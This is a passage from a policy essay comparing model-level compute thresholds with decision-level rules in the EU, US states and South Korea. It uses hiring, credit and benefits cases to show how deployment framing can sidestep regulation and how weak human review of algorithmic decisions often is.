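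Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. The Commission could address successive modifications by counting all changes since the original model and adding an absolute limit of 10^25 FLOP alongside the one-third share. For models distilled from unreleased ones, it could require providers to name any model above the threshold that they used to train a smaller one. Addressing distillation from a competitor's model would require the competitor's cooperation, and no change to how training compute is counted can capture what a user does with a finished model.

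## Avoiding decision-level thresholds through deployment framing

Decision-level thresholds cover how people use a finished model, but the companies that sell and use the software are the first to describe that use. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for office jobs. A vendor's software scores each applicant, the employer interviews the 100 with the highest scores, and the software emails a rejection to the other 900.

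Once all the laws are in force, this process will fall under the GDPR, the AI Act's high-risk list, Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's rules on automated decisions. The employer or the vendor could try to avoid these laws by calling the score a recommendation, having a recruiter approve the rejections, dividing the software into smaller steps, or stating that the product is not meant for hiring, but none of these changes would get any of the 900 an interview.

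### Calling the score a recommendation

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An employer whose software scores and rejects job applicants can switch off the automatic emails, rename the score a "recommendation" and have a recruiter send the rejections. The employer can then argue that the recruiter decides.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a loan applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

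The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when it grants, refuses or ends a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that applicants would be left with a gap in protection if only the lender's step counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to them, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked.

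The hiring vendor is in much the same position as SCHUFA. It produces a score that someone else acts on, and the recruiter probably can't explain why an applicant got 41 instead of 74. If the employer built the software itself, there is no separate scoring company, so applying the ruling requires a further inference, but the Court's broad reading of "decision" makes that inference fairly safe.

The ruling is harder to apply when the recruiter sometimes departs from the score, because the Court gave no figure for "draws strongly". A recruiter who follows 99 per cent of the recommendations presumably draws strongly on them, and one who follows 60 per cent may not. A rejected applicant needs the employer's records to prove that the recruiter did, because the applicant sees only the decision in their own case.

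Later rulings have made it somewhat easier to get an explanation. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must submit the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

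In late December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA ruling to employment. The country's public employment service used software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its counsellors were supposed to treat the estimate as a second opinion. The court held that the estimate could be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether it did.

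Renaming the score is less effective under Colorado's "materially influence" test, which specifically covers ranking. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count, and that the attorney general may define the phrase further by regulation. The employer in the example could hardly call its ranking clerical, because it determines who gets an interview.

California's "substantially replace" test is much easier to avoid. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a person treats as a key factor, but the state's privacy agency dropped that phrase before adopting the rules. California's separate employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision, so an employer that is not covered by the privacy rules can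 still be liable if its software discriminates.

### Adding a person who approves nearly everything

An employer could meet most of California's conditions for human involvement on paper by giving the recruiter an hour of training in reading the scores and adding a sentence to the job description that lets the recruiter change the result. The remaining condition, that the recruiter actually reviews the score along with other information, is harder to fake and to check.

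If the recruiter spends 20 seconds on each of the 900 rejections, the work takes five hours and, at €40 an hour, costs the employer €200. This gives only the appearance of a human decision. Spending ten minutes on each would be closer to a real one, but would take 150 hours and cost €6,000.

European data protection authorities anticipated this. In their joint 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, they warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

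The AI Act classifies a system by what it is for, which a recruiter's approval doesn't change. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement therefore has "no effect" on whether a listed system is high-risk. The Act requires human oversight of systems because they are high-risk, so it would make little sense for that oversight to cancel the classification.

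Human involvement can still matter indirectly, because a provider may cite what people do before or after the software runs as evidence that the software performs only a minor task. That argument falls under the exemption in Article 6(3), the vendor's most promising way to avoid the AI Act.

### Splitting the decision into preparatory steps

The vendor now sells its product as four modules. The first copies degrees, dates and job titles from each CV into a form. The second compares the form with the job description, the third sorts the applicants, and the fourth books interviews. The vendor describes each one as an aid to the recruiter.

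Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, quotes the four conditions, at least one of which the system must meet:

- it performs "a narrow procedural task";
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished;
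- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless there is proper human review;
- it performs "a preparatory task" to an assessment on the high-risk list.

The last condition is the most attractive to providers because almost anything that happens before a rejection could be called preparatory. The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. But Data Protection Report points out that a provider whose system meets one of them does not have to assess further whether the system is risky. The dispute is therefore likely to focus much more on how to describe the task than on what happens to the applicants.

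The draft's recruitment examples show how fine the distinctions are. A CV parser, like the vendor's first module, or software that schedules interviews can be exempt, but software that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt as performing a narrow procedural task, but not if it works out the necessary qualifications itself. This makes sense because setting the qualifications already excludes some applicants.

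Two rules make it harder for the four-module product to use the exemption. One is that a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the exemption's conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work. The second and third modules evaluate how well each applicant suits the job, so they can't use the exemption. The rule also applies to software that evaluates recruiters. Data Protection Report gives the draft's example of a system that looks for unusual decisions by a recruiter in light of the recruiter's personal characteristics.

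Under the other rule, the European Commission treats AI systems that work together to influence a decision about a person as one system, expressly to prevent products from being designed to avoid regulation. An exemption for one module does not apply if the combination shapes key aspects of the decision. The same rule covers agents that divide the work among themselves. A module can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output is not used in examining individual applicants.

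The AI Act may have a gap where one of the parts is not AI. Suppose the employer buys only the parser and writes its own filter, which rejects anyone without a degree and five years' experience. The filter follows fixed rules, so it is outside the Act, and the parser evaluates nobody. The Commission could argue that the parser feeds the decision, but its rule on combined products refers to several AI systems, and this employer uses only one. The GDPR has no such gap. The guidelines are also still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

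Colorado's exclusion for tools that only summarise or organise information would probably exempt the parser but not the sorting module. Selling the modules separately would not by itself exempt the vendor, because a vendor that supplies one component can still be a "developer" with its own duties if it designed or marketed that component for use in covered software.

### Registration after the 2026 amendment

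A provider that relies on Article 6(3) classifies its own product, and nobody has to approve its reasoning before it starts selling. Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting providers choose how to assess risk invites "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever interpretation of risk suits it. For example, a company that collects little data on harm may observe no harm and then estimate its probability as zero.

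The Act guards against this mainly through public disclosure. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have dropped the registration duty. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council and Parliament kept it after objections from the EU's data protection bodies.

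The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty but reduces what the provider must enter. It removes the original Act's requirements to summarise briefly the grounds for considering the system not high-risk and to list the member states where the system is available. The provider must still state the system's intended purpose and which of the four conditions it relies on. National authorities can request the full assessment.

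For the hiring product, the public entry might therefore show "supports recruiters in reviewing applications" and "preparatory task" without reasons. A journalist or a trade union could see that the vendor had claimed the exemption but would have little basis for disputing it. Leaving out the reasons also spares the provider little work, since it must write them down anyway and would only have had to publish a short summary.

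An authority that suspects a mistake can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. If it finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules, the provider faces a fine under Article 80 of the Act. An honest mistake and a deliberate misclassification can produce the same database entry, so the internal assessment may become the main evidence of what the provider intended.

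### Stating that the product is not meant for hiring

The vendor could instead sell a general "document ranking assistant" and prohibit its use for recruitment in the terms of service. The AI Act makes this possible because it defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own statements. The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose.

The European Commission considers the provider's materials together. If they present a product as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the product's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the rest of the provider's materials promote it. For example, a provider that bans recruitment in its terms but shows a stack of CVs in its advertisement would still have a high-risk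 system.

If the exclusion is clear and consistent, Article 25 moves the duties to the customer, because a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. This includes an employer that asks a general chatbot to rank job applicants. Data Protection Report warns that companies can become providers by accident, for instance by building an agent to sift CVs, and recommends technical controls as well as a written policy to prevent this.

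The employer would then have to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, prepare technical documentation, affix the EU's CE mark and register the system. To do this, it would need information about the software that only the vendor has. Article 25(2), as amended by the EU in 2026, requires the original provider to supply documentation, explain known limitations and give the new provider access for testing. The amendment also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

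However, the duty to cooperate does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion therefore frees the vendor from both the high-risk duties and the duty to help the customer meet them. This is partly fair, because a vendor that really doesn't want its product used in recruitment shouldn't have to prepare the paperwork for it. But the employer becomes responsible for a system it cannot fully document, and may have no lawful option except to stop using it. This protects people only if a regulator finds out what the employer's recruiters are typing into a chatbot.

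Colorado's law considers a wider range of vendor conduct. It covers components that a company designed, marketed, documented, advertised, configured or contracted for use in covered decisions, so a vendor that sets up its "document assistant" for a personnel department has probably configured it for hiring. A vendor without actual knowledge of the use is generally exempt. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a vendor is also generally not liable for discrimination when a customer uses the product outside its intended or documented purposes. The employer's duties don't depend on how the vendor labels the product.

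The table shows how the four changes would work if the software still determined who gets an interview.

| Change | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the score a recommendation | Covered if the recruiter draws strongly on it | High-risk | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter really reviews the case |
| Add a person who approves nearly everything | Covered if the approval is only a formality | High-risk | Covered | Covered if the person doesn't analyse the information, which is hard to prove |
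| Split the software into steps | Covered if the final output largely decides | High-risk as a whole; a separate parser may be exempt | Covered, except tools that only organise information | Depends on the recruiter |
| State that it is not for hiring | Covered | The employer becomes the provider if the exclusion is genuine | Employer covered; vendor exempt if it doesn't know | Employer covered |

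### How employers classified themselves in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best evidence of what happens when employers decide for themselves whether a hiring law applies. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool in the city must have had an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

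The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions. This wording looks broader than California's, but the city's consumer protection department narrowed it by regulation. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Employers can meet the weighting test without reducing the software's influence. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total in which the software's score counts for 45 per cent and a recruiter's rating for 55 per cent. The scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, but the recruiter gives nearly everyone about 70, with a standard deviation of 2. The share of the variation in the totals that comes from the software, if the two marks are unrelated, is

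(0.45 × 20)² / [(0.45 × 20)² + (0.55 × 2)²] ≈ 0.985

The software determines almost the entire ranking, but the recruiter's rating formally has more weight. An employer could therefore reasonably conclude that it does not have to conduct an audit or notify anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent).

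An outsider cannot tell from these figures whether the other employers broke the law. An employer may publish nothing because it uses no such software, because it has decided that its software falls outside the definition, or because it is ignoring its duties. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". The 18 audit reports would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but under 8 per cent if 235 did.

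Self-classification may also have distorted the published audits. Auditors compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group, and American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but an employer that receives a bad result has a reason to reconsider whether the law applies to its tool. If it decides that the law doesn't apply, the public would never see the audit.

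When companies disclose nothing, a regulator can ask for their records, but the city rarely did. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) audited the city's work in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases are unconfirmed, and the auditors faced the same vague definition as the city, but the difference is too large to be explained by the definition alone.

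The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. A better helpline would help only slightly, because applicants who get no notice don't know that software rejected them. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

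### Whether a reviewer changes the outcome

Laws that exempt decisions with a human in the process rely on the human to improve the result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies from several countries and found little evidence that people can perform the tasks the policies assign them, such as spotting the software's errors and correcting its biases. He also argued that oversight rules can make matters worse by giving an agency a reason to adopt a flawed tool, since a person will supposedly catch the mistakes, and by letting the agency blame that person for any that are missed.

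Experiments on hiring mostly support the first part of the argument. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues (2025), working for the European Commission's research service, asked 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, but participants' own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

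Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025) found a similar pattern in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In their study, 528 people screened equally qualified applicants for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one racial group. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose applicants from each group at equal rates. When the system strongly favoured one group, they followed its recommendations in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

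The participants in that study were not professional recruiters and no jobs were at stake, so the 90 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often recruiters defer at work. The applicants were also equally qualified, which gave participants little reason to disagree with the system. This matters less for an employer with 1,000 applications, because many of those applicants are also hard to tell apart.

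How much work it takes to disagree also affects how well people catch AI errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A recruiter who can confirm an AI's rejection with a click, but must write a paragraph to overturn it, has the same incentive to agree.

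Some evidence from real work is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the county's software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. They could look at information about the family that the score did not reflect.

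In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, according to official figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Staff had little time and worried about having to justify a change. Poland later abandoned the system.

So Green is right that a law shouldn't assume review works, though the Allegheny case shows that it sometimes does. He would require agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works in tests, and then to submit this evidence for public approval. Public approval would be excessive for private employers, but the evidence requirement would fit them just as well.

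### Conditions for real review

The reviewer first needs the authority to overturn the result, which Colorado and California both require, and must be able to use it without asking a superior or missing a productivity target. In the hiring example, the recruiter also has to see applicants whom the software excluded. Many employers would have the recruiter study only the 100 applicants on the shortlist, which does nothing for the other 900.

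The next condition is information, on which Colorado's law is the most detailed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a reviewer there must have the application and enough information about the output to understand its purpose, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The law sets these standards only for reviews that rejected applicants request, but they would also make a good test of whether a human took part in the original decision.

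None of these laws sets a minimum review time, probably because the right amount varies. A regulator could still compare the time a reviewer spends with the amount of material to be read. A recruiter who confirms a rejection every 20 seconds cannot be reading two-page CVs, even if the job description requires it. It also matters whether reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on AI advice, for instance by having them decide before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, although participants liked them less.

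The last condition is a measured override rate, the share of the software's results that reviewers change. A rate near zero is a reason to investigate, but the rate means little unless someone also checks whether the overrides were right. Suppose 90 of the 900 rejections are mistakes, and a reviewer overturns 45 rejections, an override rate of 5 per cent. A careful reviewer might correct 40 mistakes this way, while a careless one who chose at random would correct 4 or 5 on average and give interviews to about 40 people who should not have had them.

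An employer can tell them apart by planting test cases. It could add 60 applications that experienced recruiters agree deserve an interview, give them low scores, and count how many the reviewer approves for interview anyway. If the reviewer approves 30, the detection rate is 50 per cent, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The reviewer would then probably miss half of the software's wrongful rejections, as long as the planted mistakes resemble the real ones.

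A law could make an exemption for human decisions depend on such a test. The employer would log how long each review took, what the software recommended and what the reviewer decided. It would lose the exemption if reviewers missed most of the planted errors. Colorado already requires employers to keep compliance records for three years, though not this kind of log. The test would take far less time than the 150 hours of careful review, and it would give an authority evidence it could not get from the job title of the person who clicked "confirm".

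## The same cases under both thresholds, and ways to combine them

Testing reviewers helps only where a law gives people a reviewer. The six cases below differ in the model's capability, the task and the possible harm.

The model-level test in the table is the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the decision-level test is the AI Act's high-risk list. The last column also covers the GDPR, the American laws and Canada's Directive. The consequence ratings are the author's illustration, not measurements.

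The bank's model has a few dozen parameters and scores 200,000 applicants a year. The benefits model is the 70-billion-parameter student from the distillation example, with a training compute count of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The network agent has administrator rights at an ordinary company with 5,000 employees. The biological model resembles ESM3.

| Case | Scale of consequence (author's illustration) | Above the model-level threshold? | Above the decision-level threshold? | Must a person decide? |
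|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small credit-scoring model at a large bank | High: many people, serious losses, mostly reversible | No | Yes | Usually only if the applicant asks for a review |
| Frontier chatbot drafting routine letters | Low: many people, trivial errors | Yes | No | No |
| Distilled open-weight model screening benefit claims | High: many poor households, partly reversible | No | Yes | In Canada, at Levels III and IV; in the EU, it depends on national law |
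| Frontier agent maintaining a company network | High: errors are rare but could destroy data or halt the business | Yes | No | No |
| Narrow biological design model | Very high: unlikely, but could kill many people | No | No | No |
| System recommending military targets | Very high: deaths, irreversible | Excluded | Excluded | Only for nuclear weapons, by political commitment |

The model-level threshold covers the letter-writing case and the network agent because both use a frontier model. It doesn't distinguish between them, although the worst likely result is an awkward letter in the first case and the loss of a company's files in the second. It doesn't cover the bank or the benefits office, where the harm depends on how many people the system judges and what they lose.

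The decision-level threshold covers the bank and the benefits office but not the letters. It misses the network agent, whose commands are not decisions about a named person. Both thresholds miss the biological model, which takes little compute to train and does harm only if someone later builds what it designed.

Legislators left the military system out on purpose, so a better measure of compute or consequence would not bring it under the law. South Korea's AI law similarly exempts defence and national security, and APC (2025), a network of civil society groups, counts this exemption among the law's controversial points. If an army builds its system on a frontier model also sold to civilians, the provider keeps its EU duties for the civilian product, but those duties don't cover the choice of targets.

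The last column does not match the ratings well. Canada may require an official to decide a benefit claim, although a later payment can repair much of the damage from a mistake. None of these laws requires anyone to approve a command that wipes a server. Rules on human decisions grew out of data protection and administrative law, which protect people when an organisation decides their cases. Wiping a server does not decide anyone's case.

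### Either threshold, or both

A legislator could apply the law when a case crosses either threshold, or only when it crosses both. Five of the six cases have a high or very high rating.

| Rule | High-rated cases covered, out of five | Routine letters covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level threshold alone | 1 (network agent) | Yes |
| Decision-level threshold alone | 2 (credit, benefits) | No |
| Either threshold suffices | 3 (network agent, credit, benefits) | Yes |
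| Both are required | 0 | No |

The two thresholds mostly cover different cases, so a rule that applies when either is met covers many more of the six than one threshold alone, and a rule that requires both covers none. But six cases picked for their differences can't show what share of harmful uses each rule would cover in practice.

Regulating every system above either threshold has the drawback of covering the letters. That is tolerable if each threshold brings its own duties. The chatbot's provider would test the model for dangerous abilities, which is worth doing because the same model can also run the network agent. A single duty for everything above either threshold would be unworkable, since having a person approve every letter would be as impractical as having one approve every discount in the shopping app.

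An "either" rule also has the faults of both thresholds. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticise HB 1709, a Texas bill covering AI decisions that materially affect access to jobs and services. They point out that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement.

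A rule that applies only when both thresholds are met would cost much less to enforce, but it would be easy to avoid. The law would apply if the benefits office switched to a frontier model and stop applying if it switched back to the distilled model, even if that model made more mistakes. Such a rule would have met Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model, but it would have made his objection about small but dangerous models harder to answer.

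Requiring a case to meet both thresholds works better as a condition for extra duties than for ordinary ones. When fifty benefit offices use the same frontier model to decide claims, the decisions seriously affect individuals, and the offices may make the same errors. A legislator could require those offices to report errors to the model's provider and to one another, in addition to their ordinary duties.

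### How the two parts of the AI Act connect

The AI Act imposes duties when either threshold is met, with separate duties for each. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, when one company builds another's model into a product for the EU market, the model's provider keeps the model duties and the company that builds the system takes on the system duties. An exception applies if the model's provider has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU.

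The provider gives companies that build on its model mainly documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. It does not have to share its full risk assessment, and it reports serious incidents to the AI Office, not to every company that has built on the model.

In the benefits case, even the documentation may be missing. A laboratory distils the model and publishes the distilled model's parameters under an open licence. Because this model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the laboratory can be exempt from the documentation duty. A software firm downloads the model, uses it to build a screening tool and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The benefits office, as deployer, assigns staff to oversee the system.

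Suppose the teacher model associated frequent changes of address with dishonesty, and the student learned this from its answers. The laboratory had no duty to look for that fault in a benefits setting. The software firm must test its system but may not think to test for this, and it can't inspect the teacher. Staff at the benefits office see one suspicious claim at a time. Women who have moved repeatedly to escape a violent partner could lose their income before anyone notices the pattern.

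The Act makes the software firm responsible for the system, which is reasonable because the firm chose the model and could have picked a better documented one. But legal responsibility doesn't give the firm the information it needs. Requiring the laboratory to disclose the teacher model and the distillation method would help more than another warning to the benefits office.

In the network agent case, the model's provider assesses systemic risk, another company connects the model to maintenance software, and the customer grants the agent administrator rights. Those rights create most of the danger, but no one has to assess them under the Act's main duties, because they are not part of the model and maintaining an ordinary company network is not on the high-risk list.

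In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found no clear, consistent boundary between a model and a system. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under that definition, the agent's access rights are part of the system, but the definition doesn't require anyone to assess them if the law doesn't regulate the system.

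The boundary between model and system can still decide a case. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components added around the model had elicited the behaviour.

Modifications make it harder to tell who has which duties. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act itself does not address who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The Commission's one-third criterion partly fills that gap for models. For systems, the European think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value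 chain.

### South Korea's compute threshold and its high-impact category

South Korea's AI Basic Act also includes both thresholds. It took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a presidential decree that implements it. Each threshold has further conditions, so the law covers less than it would if meeting either threshold were enough.

For models, South Korea's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary by the US International Trade Administration, the criteria also include state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a model must meet all the criteria. Unlike in the EU, crossing the compute threshold therefore doesn't create a presumption that the provider has to rebut.

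A developer whose model qualifies must manage risks throughout the model's life, update its risk assessments every quarter and report a safety incident to the science ministry within 24 hours. It then has seven days to send an initial response report and 15 days to report on the resolution.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect, the government believed no model anywhere met the criteria. But researchers had estimated in April 2025 that two public models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Either the ministry used different estimates or it thought these models failed one of the other conditions. Both explanations show how much discretion the extra conditions give the regulator.

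"High-impact AI" is the decision-level category. The statute, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists areas such as energy, health care, transport, loan assessments, hiring and decisions by public bodies about eligibility. To qualify, a system in a listed area must also have the potential to significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The ministry's guidelines turn this into two steps. Under a draft summarised in the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), the assessment combines the probability of harm with its severity and includes how far the system raises the risk above the existing level.

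The guidelines treat human decisions very differently than the EU does. Eichen explains that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. A bank's lending system would therefore be high-risk in the EU but probably not high-impact in South Korea if loan officers actually make the decisions. The rule doesn't apply to every sector. Medical devices, for example, are classified under a separate law on digital medical products.

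South Korea's approach gives the bank a good reason to hire competent reviewers, because employing them exempts it from duties to manage risk, explain results and keep documentation. But an applicant may get no explanation because an officer was involved, even if the officer was wrong. The bank also assesses itself before deployment. It can ask the ministry to confirm its assessment, but the ministry's answer does not bind a court.

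Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised a more basic problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November. Kang's example, reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) for ZDNet Korea, was a bank that screens loans with a model it built itself. The Act applies to businesses that "provide" AI or services using it. The bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally, so it need not even tell applicants about the AI. Kang wanted the law to rule out this reading, without claiming that it is correct.

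If the argument succeeded, the first case in the table would fall outside both Korean thresholds. The applicant might still have rights under the Personal Information Protection Act, which Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025 Comparisons* (2025) compares with the GDPR. The Act lets people seek an explanation or human review of automated decisions and reject some of them, but the right not to be subject to such a decision applies to entirely automated ones. If a loan officer merely consulted the score, the applicant could have trouble using either Korean law.

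The two Korean categories connect when a company builds a high-performance model into a high-impact system. The company may count as having substantially modified the model, and then takes on the developer's safety duties. The same may apply to a company that changes the deployment environment in a way that expands the model's use. The EU's main criterion for modified models counts only the added compute, and connecting a model to a benefits database adds almost none.

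Enforcement is light for now. The government is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The minister's power to order a company to correct or stop a violation matters more. *The Law of Stop* (2026) interprets this power as allowing the minister to halt a high-impact service until the operator has its safety measures, including human oversight, in place.

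Critics want to change the mix in opposite directions. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, recommends dropping the compute threshold and having the country's AI safety institute test deployed systems in high-impact sectors. That would give regulators better evidence about systems used in credit and benefits decisions, but tests after deployment come too late for a model whose first misuse could be catastrophic. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that a bill from August 2026 would instead let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety. Designation could in principle cover a biological model too small for any compute threshold.

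### Developer, cost, model and impact

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a group of experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) at his request. The report sorts thresholds more finely, by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself or its impact.

A threshold based on the developer might use revenue. The report's example from outside AI is the Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping. A threshold based on the resources used in training can measure compute or money, such as SB 1047's $100 million threshold. One based on the model would use test results, and one based on impact might count users or incidents.

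The six cases fall under different tests. A revenue test would cover the bank but give a regulator no information about the bank's software. A cost test covers the letters and the network agent. A test of biological abilities could identify the design model, provided someone has a reason to run it. A count of affected people would cover the bank and the benefits office, but only after they started using their systems. It would miss a biological model with 200 users.

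The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers that exceed both a revenue and a compute threshold, so a young company below the revenue threshold is exempt from them even if it trains a frontier model.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks counts. They offer the figure and the use of spending as the measure as illustrations, and they leave open how strict the duties should be.

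Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion a year. It trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, distils a student model with 10^25, fine-tunes the student for programming and runs forty copies of it together as an agent. Under a compute threshold, a regulator has to work out which of these is a new model and which operations count towards it. The company threshold covers all of them because it applies to the developer, even if the teacher is never released.

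A laboratory therefore gains nothing by distilling or fine-tuning a model. The law could require it to report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or deploys, and to report separately before a major decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that nothing of legal importance would depend on where one model ends and the next begins.

The threshold also covers risks that no single model contains. A developer might keep one model that carries out tasks skilfully but has little information about pathogens, and a weaker one trained on dangerous biological data. Each could pass its own assessment, even though the two together could do things that neither can do alone. A spy can also steal a company's algorithmic secret, or an employee can sabotage its monitoring unnoticed, without changing a model's compute.

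Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that thresholds based on dangerous abilities give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would trigger regulation. A company that already has duties because of its spending loses less by looking.

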